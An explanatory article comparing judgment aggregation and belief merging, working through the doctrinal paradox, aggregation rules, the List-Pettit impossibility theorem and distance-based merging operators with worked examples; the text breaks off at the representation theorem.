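# Judgment aggregation and belief merging: how to choose between them for a collective decision

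## Two ways to combine conflicting opinions

Judgment aggregation and belief merging are two logical theories of how a group of people or computer programs can turn conflicting opinions into one consistent position. Each member's views are consistent on their own, but the members' views conflict when combined, and the group still has to return a verdict, answer a query or act.

Courts, committees and expert panels regularly face this problem, and so do engineers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* includes examples of sensors that disagree and of units in one hospital that keep separate patient records. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, add the case of combining the inputs of several AI agents. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, describes a program that should recommend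 *The Lord of the Rings* only to a user who is over thirteen, has watched at least two other fantasy films and has not expressed a dislike of the books. The program gathers those facts from different places on the web, and they may contradict one another.

In judgment aggregation, every member answers the same fixed list of linked yes/no questions, and a rule combines the answers. In belief merging, each source contributes whatever it believes, without a fixed list of questions, and a merging method picks the states of the world that best fit all the sources. The two can lead the same group to different conclusions, so anyone who designs a collective decision has to choose between them or find a way to use both.

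### The logical vocabulary

Both theories are based on propositional logic. In a contract dispute, for example, let p stand for "the contract forbade the defendant to do a certain thing" and q for "the defendant did it". Each is an *atom*, a basic statement that is either true or false. Connectives build larger formulas from atoms: ¬p (not p), p ∧ q (p and q), p ∨ q (p or q, or both), p → q (if p then q) and p ↔ q (p and q are both true or both false).

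An *interpretation* assigns true or false to every atom, and so describes one possible state of the world. Two atoms give four interpretations, which logicians write as 11, 10, 01 and 00, with p first. In 10, the contract forbade the act and the defendant did not do it. A *model* of a formula is an interpretation that makes it true. The formula p ∨ q has three models (11, 10 and 01), p ∧ q has only 11, and p ∧ ¬p has none.

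A set of formulas is *consistent* if at least one interpretation makes all of them true. It *entails* a formula if every interpretation that makes the whole set true also makes that formula true. Only the interpretation 11 makes both p and p → q true, so the set {p, p → q} entails q. Adding ¬q makes the set inconsistent, although any two of the three formulas are consistent together. Much of the trouble with majority voting comes from sets like this one.

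A *belief base* is the set of formulas one source believes, and it may leave questions open. For example, a source with the base {p} believes that the contract forbade the act but has no view about what the defendant did. Its base therefore has two models, 11 and 10, either of which could be the real world as far as the source knows. A *profile* is the list of all the members' inputs. An *integrity constraint*, written μ, is a formula that the collective result must satisfy, such as a legal rule or a budget limit.

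In judgment aggregation, the *agenda* is the fixed list of formulas on which every member must judge, an *issue* is one formula on that list, and a *judgment set* is one member's answers to all the issues. On the agenda p, q, p ∧ q, a judge who thinks that the contract forbade the act but that the defendant did not do it answers yes, no, no, written 100. Unlike the digits of an interpretation, these digits stand for answers, and an issue may be a compound formula such as p ∧ q. Some versions of the theory also allow the answer "undetermined", written "?", so a member who believes only p would answer 1??.

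Neither theory, in its basic form, represents degrees of confidence. List and Pettit (2002) state in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that a person may judge that something is probable, but either makes that judgment or does not.

### Three judges and a contract

Judgment aggregation became a subject of study because of a case described by two law professors, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Their best-known version is in *The One and the Many* (1993), an article on appellate courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. We add a third atom, r, to p and q, for "the defendant is liable". The law holds the defendant liable if and only if the contract forbade the act and the defendant did it, so the integrity constraint is (p ∧ q) ↔ r. Four of the eight interpretations satisfy this constraint: 111, 100, 010 and 000. The judges vote as follows.

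| | Obligation (p) | Action (q) | Liability (r) | Judgment set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | 111 |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no | 100 |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no | 010 |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | 110 |

Every judge has applied the law correctly, but the majority result, 110, violates it because the court would find that both conditions for liability hold and that the defendant is not liable. Kornhauser and Sager called this puzzle the *doctrinal paradox*. Later writers use the name for any case in which majority voting on linked issues gives an inconsistent result although each voter is consistent.

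Judges 1 and 2 form the majority on obligation, and judges 1 and 3 form the majority on action. Only judge 1 belongs to both majorities, so the conclusion gets one vote out of three and fails.

A court can avoid the contradiction by voting on only some of the propositions. If the judges vote on p and q and derive r from the law, the result is 111 and the defendant loses. If they vote only on r, the defendant wins two to one. The verdict therefore depends on the voting procedure even though the judges' opinions are the same, which troubled Kornhauser and Sager. They thought neither procedure was always better and proposed that the judges openly discuss which one to use and then take a "metavote" on it.

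Voting on the reasons can even commit a group to a decision that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine a worker-owned company where three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. All three therefore reject the sacrifice, but each condition passes by two votes to one, so a group that votes on the conditions commits itself to the sacrifice.

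The paradox can also arise without a legal rule. Dietrich and List give three experts three statements about the year 2050. The first is that the concentration of greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level (p), the second is that if it does, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free (p → q), and the third is that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free (q). The experts answer 111, 100 and 010, just like the judges. The majority accepts the first two statements and rejects the third, which gives the same inconsistent set {p, p → q, ¬q}. The meaning of "if" is enough to link these issues, so no outside constraint is needed.

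Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, observe that such a split can occur in any group of three or more that faces a decision with at least two parts. The parts can come up months apart, as in List and Pettit's example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to vote in September on cuts elsewhere, with its two earlier votes on record.

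### Three sources without a common list

The judges all answered the same questions. Separate databases seldom do. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017), in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*, start from three belief bases that cover different ground:

- K₁ = {a, b → c}
- K₂ = {a, b}
- K₃ = {¬a}

For example, suppose three hospital units keep records on the same patient, where a means "the patient is allergic to penicillin", b means "the patient takes warfarin" (a blood thinner) and c means "the patient needs regular blood tests". The first unit has recorded the allergy and the rule that this patient needs the tests if they take warfarin. The second has recorded the allergy and the warfarin. The third has recorded only that there is no allergy.

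No interpretation makes all three bases true, because two of them contain a and the third contains ¬a. But the units disagree only about a, so the group can keep b and b → c, which together entail c, that the patient needs regular blood tests. No unit could have derived c from its own records, because each base has a model in which c is false (100 for K₁, 110 for K₂ and 000 for K₃). If asked whether the patient needs the tests, each unit would have answered "undetermined".

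Only the allergy, a, remains to be settled. Two of the three bases support it, so a majority argument would add it to the merged base, whose only model would then be 111. Everaere and colleagues stress that this last step is optional, because majority operators are only one family of merging methods. Arbitration operators, another family, keep the result as close as possible to each source, and so spread dissatisfaction evenly instead of minimising its total.

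### What goes in and what comes out

The court and the hospital differ in the material that each theory accepts and in the kind of answer it returns.

| | Judgment aggregation | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | One judgment set per member: answers to the issues on the agenda | One belief base per source: whatever formulas the source believes |
| Who fixes the questions | Whoever draws up the agenda, before anyone answers | Nobody; the sources share only a stock of atoms |
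| Are gaps allowed? | In the standard form, no: every member answers every issue. Some versions accept "undetermined" | Yes. A base may leave any number of atoms open |
| What comes out | Collective answers to the issues on the agenda, or several sets of answers in case of a tie | A merged base, whose models are the interpretations that satisfy μ and fit the sources best |

The first row matters most. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Propositional Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, describe judgment aggregation as working on "partial information", because the rule uses only the members' answers and not how they reached them. This is arguably right for a court, since the law has already settled which issues bear on liability and a judge's other opinions should not affect the verdict. In the hospital, it would mean losing the useful item, the link between warfarin and blood tests, because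 it was in one unit's records and nobody would have known to ask the other units about it.

The two theories also differ in what the group chooses. Under majority voting, a group accepts or rejects one issue at a time and then has to repair the result if the collective judgments are inconsistent. A merging method chooses among whole interpretations that satisfy μ, so it can never select an incoherent result like 110 in the court case. However, some merging operators can select an interpretation that every source rejects.

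### Where the two theories came from

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) traces the present field to Kornhauser and Sager's work on courts with several judges, although Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921 had noticed problems with the same structure. In their first article on the subject, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) asked whether judges who are each consistent and coherent make a consistent and coherent court. They answered yes for consistency, meaning that the court decides like cases alike, but no for coherence, because the court's decisions may not follow from any unified set of principles even when each judge's own decisions do. They also distinguished judgments from preferences. A panel that aggregates judgments is looking for the correct answer, so it would be good for an infallible judge to dictate the result, but this reasoning does not apply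 to an election, which aggregates preferences. Around 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit extended the courtroom puzzle to any group that wants to give reasons for what it does, and called it the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit then expressed the problem in propositional logic and proved in 2002 that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgments if it accepts every profile of rational members, gives all members equal weight, and settles every issue in the same way, using only the members' judgments on that issue.

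Belief merging came out of work on databases and on belief revision, the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when new information arrives. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out the classic theory of revision in 1985. In revision, new information normally takes priority, so someone who has heard from a friend that Rob has no children drops that belief on hearing from Rob that he has one. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, reserve merging for the case where no source takes precedence over the others. Baral and colleagues had approached that case in the early 1990s by pooling all the databases and, where the pool was inconsistent, selecting consistent subsets of it that were as large as possible. However, the pool does not record how many sources supported each formula. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three out of four medical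 experts hold that a vaccine works in people over 65 and one denies it, and the method leaves the question open. Other researchers in the 1990s worked on arbitration between two equally reliable sources, and Lin and Mendelzon introduced a majority principle. Konieczny and Pino Pérez brought both ideas into one framework. In its standard form, reached in 2002, an operator takes a profile of belief bases and an integrity constraint and returns a merged base, subject to nine postulates of rational behaviour, IC0 to IC8. In 2006 Gabriella Pigozzi applied an operator of this kind to the judges' problem.

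## Judgment aggregation: voting on a fixed list of linked questions

A group that uses judgment aggregation fixes its agenda, collects a judgment set from every member, applies a rule to the sets and then checks that the result is consistent. The court in the contract case had three issues on its agenda: obligation (p), action (q) and liability (r). In the formal theory the agenda also contains the negation of each issue, so a judge who answers no on p accepts the formula ¬p. Including the negations allows a rule to require more votes for p than for ¬p.

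The standard theory accepts only judgment sets that are complete, with an answer on each issue, and consistent with the integrity constraint. The law leaves each judge four such sets, so three judges can produce 64 profiles, and a rule must return a result for every one. Majority voting on each issue violates the constraint in six of them, where one judge holds 111, another 100 and the third 010. Judges do not pick their positions at random, so 6/64 is not the probability of a paradox. But the court cannot exclude these profiles, and it needs another rule when one occurs.

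### Several rules for the same three votes

Under *issue-by-issue majority*, the group accepts a formula if more than half of its members do. This rule led the court to the contradictory 110.

*Quota rules* replace "more than half" with a number of votes that the group chooses separately for each formula. Grossi and Pigozzi show in *Judgment Aggregation* (2014) that a group of n members can never accept both p and ¬p if the two quotas add up to more than n, and always accepts at least one if they add up to at most n + 1. A group that wants exactly one answer therefore needs quotas that add up to n + 1. For three judges, that means a quota of two for each, or three for one and one for the other.

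Suppose the court answers yes on an issue only if all three judges do, and no otherwise. The result is 000, meaning no obligation, no action and no liability. This satisfies the law, as it would for any profile, because all three judges accept r exactly when all three accept both p and q. But the court would deny two findings that were each made by two of its three judges, and adopt a combination that none of them holds.

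A group can also set the same high quota for yes and for no, and leave an issue open when neither side reaches it. Call a set of formulas *minimally inconsistent* if it is inconsistent but removing any one formula makes it consistent. Grossi and Pigozzi report that, to exclude contradictions, the quota must exceed n − n/k votes, where n is the number of members and k is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. In the court, that set is {p, q, ¬r}, so the quota must exceed two thirds of the votes. If three formulas each pass this quota, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three. That member is consistent, so the three formulas are consistent too. Nine judges would need seven votes. Three judges would need to be unanimous, so in the contract case every issue would stay open and the court would have no verdict.

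The *premise-based* rule divides the agenda into premises and conclusions. Members vote by majority on the premises, and the group derives the conclusions from the results, which in the court example makes the defendant liable. For this to work in general, the premises must be logically independent, meaning that any combination of answers to them is possible. Otherwise the paradox can reappear among the premises. List and Pettit add that the premises may not settle every other issue, leaving gaps in the result.

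Under the *conclusion-based* rule the members vote only on the conclusion, and the defendant is not liable. The court then has no collective view of p or q, so it cannot support its verdict with reasons that a majority accepts.

The premise-based rule can override a unanimous vote, as it did with the workers and their safety device. Grossi and Pigozzi discuss a defence of the rule by the economist Klaus Nehring. In his example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for negligence. Each judge doubts a different one of three legal conditions, so all three would refuse damages, but the premise-based rule awards them. Nehring argues that this can be right if the conditions are independent questions of evidence, because the votes on them then contain everything the judges know about the outcome. He gives more weight to unanimity when the members have a shared personal interest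 in the result, so his defence suits the judges better than the workers, who would lose their own pay.

Under a *sequential-priority* rule, the members vote on the issues in a fixed order. The group adopts each majority answer unless it contradicts the answers already adopted, in which case the group adopts the answer that follows from them. If the court votes in the order p, q, r, it finds the defendant liable. If it votes in the order p, r, q, it accepts the obligation, rejects liability and must then conclude that the defendant did not do the forbidden thing, although two of the three judges think the opposite. Of the six possible orders, the two with r last end in liability. The other four clear the defendant, two by denying the action and two by denying the obligation.

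| Rule | Obligation (p) | Action (q) | Liability (r) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-by-issue majority | yes | yes | no | contradictory |
| Quota: three votes for yes, one for no | no | no | no | not liable |
| Quota: three votes for yes, three for no | open | open | open | none |
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes | liable |
| Conclusion-based | open | open | no | not liable |
| Sequential, order p, q, r | yes | yes | yes | liable |
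| Sequential, order p, r, q | yes | no | no | not liable |
| Sequential, order q, r, p | no | yes | no | not liable |

Grossi and Pigozzi also describe three presidents who judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to act against it, and whether to act if and only if it has the weapons. Majorities believe there are no weapons, action is right, and the "if and only if" principle holds. If the presidents vote on the weapons first, the principle second and the action last, they don't act. If they vote on the action first and the weapons last, they act, and their official position is that the weapons exist, which only one of them believes. Whoever sets the order can influence the result, which is one form of agenda manipulation. Sometimes nobody chooses the order, as with the political party whose votes on tax and defence came earlier in the year.

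### The impossibility theorem

Every rule in the table has some defect. List and Pettit's theorem of 2002 shows that no cleverer rule would avoid them all. It concerns agendas that contain at least two atoms, p and q, and a compound such as p ∧ q. The theorem also holds with p ∨ q or p → q in its place. For a group of two or more members, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets.
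- *Collective rationality*: the result is itself complete and consistent.
- *Anonymity*: if two members exchange their judgment sets, the result stays the same.
- *Systematicity*: if exactly the same members accept one formula in one profile and another formula in another profile, the group gives both formulas the same answer.

Systematicity combines *independence* and *neutrality*. Independence requires that the collective answer to an issue depend only on the members' answers to that issue. Neutrality requires that the same pattern of votes have the same effect on every formula, including negations.

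The argument for the court's agenda is short. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a formula can matter, and the same numbers must suffice for every formula. Call a number "winning" if the group accepts any formula with that many votes. Suppose k is winning, and take a profile in which k members accept both p and q, some others accept only q, and the rest accept neither. The formula p ∧ q has k votes, so the group accepts it. To be consistent, the group must then accept q, which has more than k votes. So every number above a winning number is also winning. The group must also accept exactly one of p and ¬p, so exactly one of k and n − k is winning. The only threshold that fits both facts is "more than half". (In a group with an even number of members nothing fits, because a tie gives p and ¬p the same number of votes.)

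The conditions therefore leave issue-by-issue majority as the only candidate, and the three-judge example rules it out. The same happens in a larger odd-sized group if one member votes 111 and the others split evenly between 100 and 010.

Both steps rely on the link between the issues. The votes on p and q restrict what the group can consistently say about p ∧ q, but under independence the rule cannot use those votes to decide p ∧ q. If the agenda contained only p and q, with no constraint between them, the group could vote on each by majority and never contradict itself.

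Each rule that avoids the contradiction breaks at least one condition. The premise-based and sequential rules break independence, since the answer on r depends on votes about p and q. The quota rule that needs three votes for yes and one for no keeps independence but breaks neutrality, since it treats p and ¬p differently. It can still produce a contradiction if the judges also vote on the law itself. Suppose two judges accept the law and the action but deny the obligation and liability, and the third accepts the obligation and the action but denies the law and liability. The court then rejects the obligation, liability and the law. But the law "liable if and only if both conditions hold" is true of a case with no obligation and no liability, so the court has contradicted itself.

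Giving up anonymity does not help much either. List reports that Pauly and van Hees proved in 2006 that on the same agendas the other conditions leave only dictatorships, in which one fixed member's judgment set always becomes the group's. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors tried dropping completeness because he found it unrealistic to expect an opinion on everything. Grossi and Pigozzi report that, on agendas rich enough in logical links, this led him to oligarchies, where the group accepts whatever every member of a certain subgroup accepts. If the subgroup is the whole group, the rule is unanimity, and many issues stay open.

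A group can instead keep majority voting and hope that its members can be lined up so that, on every issue, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. List showed that majority judgments are then consistent. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle belongs to the majority on every issue, so the group's judgments are the same as that person's and equally consistent. The three judges cannot be lined up this way. Judge 1 alone accepts r, judge 2 alone rejects q and judge 3 alone rejects p, so each would have to stand at one of the two ends. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might produce such an ordering, though they acknowledge doubts about whether it does.

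### A test for safe agendas

Majority voting on an agenda always gives a consistent result if no minimally inconsistent set of formulas from the agenda has more than two members, taking any integrity constraint into account. If there is a larger set, some profile will produce a contradiction. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who accepts both formulas and is consistent, so the two formulas cannot contradict each other. Three majorities need not have a member in common, so the same argument does not rule out a contradiction among three formulas.

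For example, suppose three engineers judge whether a bridge repair will cost more than €1 million, more than €2 million and more than €3 million. Any contradictory set of answers on this agenda contains a contradictory pair, such as "more than €2 million" and "not more than €1 million". If the engineers answer 111, 110 and 000, the majority result is 110, a cost between €2 million and €3 million. No other combination of consistent answers could produce a contradictory majority result either. Grossi and Pigozzi give an example of the same kind, the agenda p, p ∧ q, p ∧ q ∧ r, where each formula is stronger than the one before.

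The agenda p, q, p ∧ q fails the test. The set {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)} is inconsistent, but any two of its formulas can be true together. If each of three members rejects a different formula in the set and accepts the other two, every formula wins by two votes to one, and the majority contradicts itself. The judges in the contract case split in this way, and the same method works on any unsafe agenda when the group divides into thirds.

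A small change in a constraint can determine whether majority voting is safe. The film recommender from the introduction had three conditions for suggesting *The Lord of the Rings*, one of which was that the user is over thirteen. Suppose several websites vote on the three conditions and on the recommendation. If the film may be recommended only if all three conditions hold, every minimally inconsistent set is a pair, such as "recommend" and "not over thirteen", so majority voting is safe. The websites might accept all three conditions and still vote against the recommendation, but this is consistent with the rule. If the rule is changed to "if and only if", the three conditions and "do not recommend" form a minimally inconsistent set of four, and the agenda is unsafe.

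### Numbers instead of yes and no

The same problem arises when expert panels estimate quantities, as they often do. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who forecast a country's productivity (GDP per worker), employment and GDP. All three agree that GDP is productivity multiplied by employment, and each expert's own figures satisfy the equation.

| | Productivity (€ per worker) | Employment (workers) | GDP (€) |
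|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

The median productivity multiplied by the median employment is €2,756 billion, but the median GDP is €2,900 billion. The averages are inconsistent too, since average productivity multiplied by average employment is €3,090 billion, which differs from the average GDP. The median is the natural counterpart of majority voting because, if yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the median of an odd number of votes is the majority's answer.

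Their Theorem 1 extends the impossibility to variables with many possible values. It keeps universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and independence, now applied to each variable, and adds two conditions. *Pairwise neutrality* requires that, when a group divides between two complete sets of estimates, a subgroup whose support is enough to carry one set against the other must also prevail if the two sides swap sets. *Reinforcement monotonicity* requires the result to stay the same if a member replaces their own estimates with the group's. No rule satisfies all six conditions when the links between the variables fail the safe-agenda test, as they do here, where any two of the median figures are compatible but all three together are not.

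Pairwise neutrality is much weaker than systematicity. It does not require the group to treat GDP and employment alike, which would make little sense, since GDP is measured in euros and employment in people. The theorem therefore covers many realistic forecasting problems that earlier results did not, because those results assumed more structured links between the variables.

The median meets every condition except collective rationality. Averaging also fails reinforcement monotonicity. If half a group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but it rises if someone who said 10 switches to 15. Adopting the complete set of estimates submitted by the most members is always consistent but violates independence, and if three experts all submit different sets, a tie-break decides the result.

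Dietrich and List consider a premise-based repair, in which the panel takes the medians for productivity and employment and calculates GDP from them, giving €2,756 billion. If the panel started from the medians for employment and GDP instead, it would calculate productivity of about €112,000 per worker, higher than the median of €106,000. The repair is reasonable when it is clear which variables depend on which. Dietrich and List doubt that there is always a criterion for deciding this in a system as interconnected as the economy or the climate.

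### For and against independence

Most escapes break independence, so it matters whether independence is worth having. Everaere and colleagues argue that it is not, using an example with six voters and six issues. The voters can be read as members of a committee. Five of the issues are whether to fund projects A to E, and the sixth is whether at least one project should go unfunded. In the first profile, members 5 and 6 would each drop only project A, while members 1 to 4 would each drop a different one of B to E. In the second profile, members 1 to 4 would fund everything and members 5 and 6 nothing.

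| Issue | Yes votes, first profile | Yes votes, second profile |
|---|---|---|
| At least one project goes without | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Fund A | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Fund B, C, D, E | 5 of 6 for each | 4 of 6 for each |

In the first profile a majority accepts each issue, but the issues can't all be accepted together, so the group has to reverse at least one answer. Everybody agrees that some project must go unfunded, and project A has the least support, so it is sensible to drop A. In the second profile the majority would fund all five projects, which is consistent, so the group should fund A. But the same four members vote for A in both profiles, so independence requires the group to give the same answer on A in both.

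The argument for funding A in the second profile depends on *majority preservation*, the principle that if issue-by-issue majority gives a complete and consistent result, the rule must return it. A defender of independence could give up this principle and reject A in both profiles. The alternative is to fund A in both, but then the committee must drop a project that five members want or abandon a view that all six share.

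The conflict is not limited to this example, because no consistent rule on this agenda is both independent and majority-preserving. Suppose judges 1 and 2 hold 111 and judge 3 holds 000. The majority result is 111, so a majority-preserving rule accepts p when exactly judges 1 and 2 do. By the same reasoning, it accepts q when exactly judges 1 and 3 do, and rejects r when only judge 1 accepts it. If the rule is also independent, it must give these same answers for the votes in the contract case, and the result is again 110, which is inconsistent.

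The economist Philippe Mongin, whom Grossi and Pigozzi quote, raised a more basic objection. He thought a group should consider its members' reasons for accepting a formula as well as their verdicts on it, and those reasons may be other issues on the agenda. Dietrich and List similarly find it odd to ignore the experts' views on productivity and employment when settling a question about GDP.

In its defence, independence protects a group against misreporting. Dietrich and List prove that a rule no member can manipulate must be independent. Suppose judge 2 believes there was an obligation but that the defendant did not breach it. Under the premise-based rule, the court finds the defendant liable. If judge 2 falsely denies the obligation, the court rejects it by two votes to one and finds the defendant not liable, as judge 2 thinks right. Under issue-by-issue majority, judge 2's vote on the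 obligation cannot affect the result on liability.

This matters a lot for judges or ministers who care about the outcome, but little for thermometers. A group that insists on independence for a linked agenda must still accept contradictions, unanswered issues or a rule that favours one answer over another. The 000 verdict suggests how strange the results of such a rule can be.

### What the group receives

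If the rule is complete, the format gives a definite answer to each issue, which is useful to a court that must release the defendant or order payment. But the group then sometimes has to decide when the votes favor neither answer. Everaere and colleagues point out that when four members vote for an issue and four against, any choice must be based on something other than the votes.

The group can also show where each answer came from. Under the premise-based rule, the court can publish that it found an obligation and an action, each by two votes to one, and that liability follows from the law. The defendant can check both counts and knows which finding to contest on appeal. The record would also show that only one of the three judges thought the defendant liable. Distance-based rules, which choose the whole judgment set closest to the members' sets, make answers harder to trace because no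 issue is settled by its own vote count.

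## Belief merging: finding the states of the world closest to all sources

Belief merging selects whole interpretations instead of building its result from votes on single issues. A *merging operator*, written Δ, turns a profile E and an integrity constraint μ into a merged base Δ(E, μ), whose models are the interpretations that satisfy μ and are closest to the sources. "Closest" can be defined in several ways, and the choice of definition can change the decision.

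### Measuring the distance to each source

The usual recipe has three steps. The first is to pick a distance d between interpretations. Most authors use the Hamming distance, the number of atoms on which two interpretations differ, so d(100, 010) = 2. The second step measures how far an interpretation ω is from a base K, using the nearest model of K:

d(ω, K) = the smallest d(ω, ω′) among all models ω′ of K

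A base that contains only p is at distance 0 from both 11 and 10, because both are models of it. An open question therefore counts neither for nor against any answer. The third step combines the distances to all n bases with a function f:

d(ω, E) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

The operator then keeps every interpretation that satisfies μ and has the lowest d(ω, E).

The three hospital units had the bases K₁ = {a, b → c}, K₂ = {a, b} and K₃ = {¬a}, where a is the allergy, b the warfarin and c the blood tests. There is no constraint, so all eight interpretations are candidates. The interpretation 111 is a model of K₁ and K₂ and is one atom away from a model of K₃, so its distances are 0, 0 and 1. The distances for 110, an allergic patient on warfarin who needs no tests, are 1, 0 and 1. If f is the sum, 111 scores 1 and every other interpretation scores at least 2. The merged base therefore contains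 the allergy, the warfarin and the blood tests.

Other choices of f differ in how they treat one large disagreement compared with several small ones. The *sum of squares* makes a distance of 3 count as 9. *Gmax* sorts each interpretation's distances from largest to smallest and compares the first numbers. The smaller number wins, and ties are decided by the next number in the list, so the worst-off source matters most. *Gmin* sorts the distances from smallest to largest and compares them in the same way, which favours interpretations that agree completely with many sources.

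Everaere and colleagues compare these functions on an abstract example with three bases. We can read it as a case where a machine has stopped, with a meaning "the pump has failed", b "the pressure is low" and c "the cable is damaged". Only a failed pump or a damaged cable can stop the machine, and having both faults always lowers the pressure, so μ is (a ∨ c) ∧ (a ∧ c → b). The first source reports that nothing is wrong, so its only model is 000. The second thinks that either the pump has failed and the pressure is low, or only the cable is damaged and the pressure is normal, so its models are 001, 110 and 111. The third reports all three problems, so its only model is 111.

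Five interpretations satisfy μ. The constraint excludes 000 and 010, which have neither fault, and 101, which has both faults and normal pressure.

| Interpretation | Distance to K₁ | Distance to K₂ | Distance to K₃ | Sum | Gmax list | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 2 | **3** | **2, 1, 0** | **5** |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 6 |
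| 110 | 2 | 0 | 1 | **3** | **2, 1, 0** | **5** |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 0 | **3** | 3, 0, 0 | 9 |

The sum leaves 001, 110 and 111 tied at 3. Everaere and colleagues write that it selects 111 alone, but the distances in their table add up to 3 for all three. The first and third sources contradict each other on every atom, so each step closer to the first is a step further from the third. An interpretation's distances to these two sources therefore always add up to 3, and only its distance to the second source affects the result.

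Gmax and the sum of squares reject 111 because it is three atoms away from the first source. They keep 001 and 110, which are at most two atoms away from every source, so the engineers would conclude that exactly one of the two faults has occurred. Gmin selects only 111 because it fully satisfies two sources, however far 111 is from the first.

### Pleasing the group or sparing the worst-off member

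The sum gives a majority operator, and Gmax gives an arbitration operator. Their results overlap in the machine example, but the two families can also lead to opposite decisions.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe four flat owners in the same block. The chair proposes a swimming pool (S), a tennis court (T) and a car park (P), and warns that building two or more will raise the rent considerably (I). The constraint is ((S ∧ T) ∨ (S ∧ P) ∨ (T ∧ P)) → I. Owners 1 and 2 want all three and do not care about the rent. Owner 3 wants nothing built and no increase. Owner 4 wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase, which the constraint rules out. The owners' bases hold wishes rather than beliefs, but the calculation is the same. The table lists six of the twelve decisions that satisfy the constraint, and none of the other six does better on either count.

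| Decision | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Sum | Gmax list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3, 3, 2, 0 |
| Pool only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Tennis court only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | **2, 2, 1, 1** |
| Car park only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | **2, 2, 1, 1** |
| Tennis court and car park, higher rent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| All three, higher rent | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | **5** | 4, 1, 0, 0 |

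With the sum, the owners build everything and the rent goes up, which is the opposite of what owner 3 wants on every point. With Gmax, they build either the tennis court or the car park, and the rent stays the same.

A majority operator must satisfy the postulate Maj, which requires that a subgroup's opinion prevail if enough copies of that subgroup join the profile. If only one owner had wanted all three facilities, the sum operator would have selected the tennis court alone or the car park alone, at a total distance of 4, over building everything, at 5. The second owner who wants all three therefore changes the result. Under Gmax, a hundred more such owners would make no difference, because building everything would still leave owner 3 at distance 4, while a single facility would leave nobody further away than 2.

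The arbitration postulate, Arb, amounts to a preference for the middle. If one source ranks ω above ω′, another ranks ω above ω″, and the two sources together rank ω′ and ω″ equally, then together they must rank ω above both. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two financial experts, one of whom expects four shares to rise (1111) while the other expects all four to fall (0000). The first expert prefers 0011 to 0000 and the second prefers it to 1111. Since the two extremes tie, an arbitration operator must rank 0011 above both. Gmax satisfies this condition and selects the six interpretations in which two shares rise and two fall. The sum fails it, because all sixteen interpretations have a total distance of 4 and so none is ruled out.

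The two families overlap for some distances. The *drastic distance* is 0 if two interpretations are identical and 1 otherwise, so the distance from a source to an interpretation depends only on whether the source accepts it. Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out that the sum and Gmax always give the same result with this distance.

### Nine conditions on a merging operator

Merging operators can be defined in many ways, so Konieczny and Pino Pérez also proposed conditions that any reasonable operator should satisfy. They call an operator an IC merging operator if it satisfies the following nine postulates.

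- *A usable result* (IC0 and IC1). The merged base satisfies μ, and it is consistent whenever μ is.
- *No change without conflict* (IC2). If the bases are consistent with one another and with μ, the merged base is simply their conjunction with μ. The first two hospital units agree, so merging them alone must give a, b and c.
- *Content over wording* (IC3). Logically equivalent bases and constraints give equivalent results, and the order of the sources makes no difference.
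- *Fairness* (IC4). Suppose two bases both satisfy μ. The result of merging them is consistent with the first if and only if it is consistent with the second.
- *Agreement between groups* (IC5 and IC6). If two groups merged separately would both select some interpretation, the combined group must select it too, and may select only interpretations that both groups would select. Say that half the flat owners find the pool and the tennis court equally good, and the other half the pool and the car park. Together they must choose the pool.
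- *Stability under tighter constraints* (IC7 and IC8). If some of the selected interpretations still satisfy a stricter constraint, they are exactly the ones that the operator selects under it. An owners' meeting that prefers the pool must not switch to the tennis court on hearing that the car park is impossible.

With a single source, merging becomes belief revision (Pigozzi 2025, *Notes to Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*), and the constraint is the new information.

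A representation theorem shows what all operators of this kind have in common. An operator satisfies the nine postulates if and only if it works as follows. It assigns to each profile E a ranking of all interpretations by plausibility, with ties allowed, and for any μ it returns the top-ranked interpretations that satisfy μ. In symbols, if ≤_E is the ranking and lower is better:

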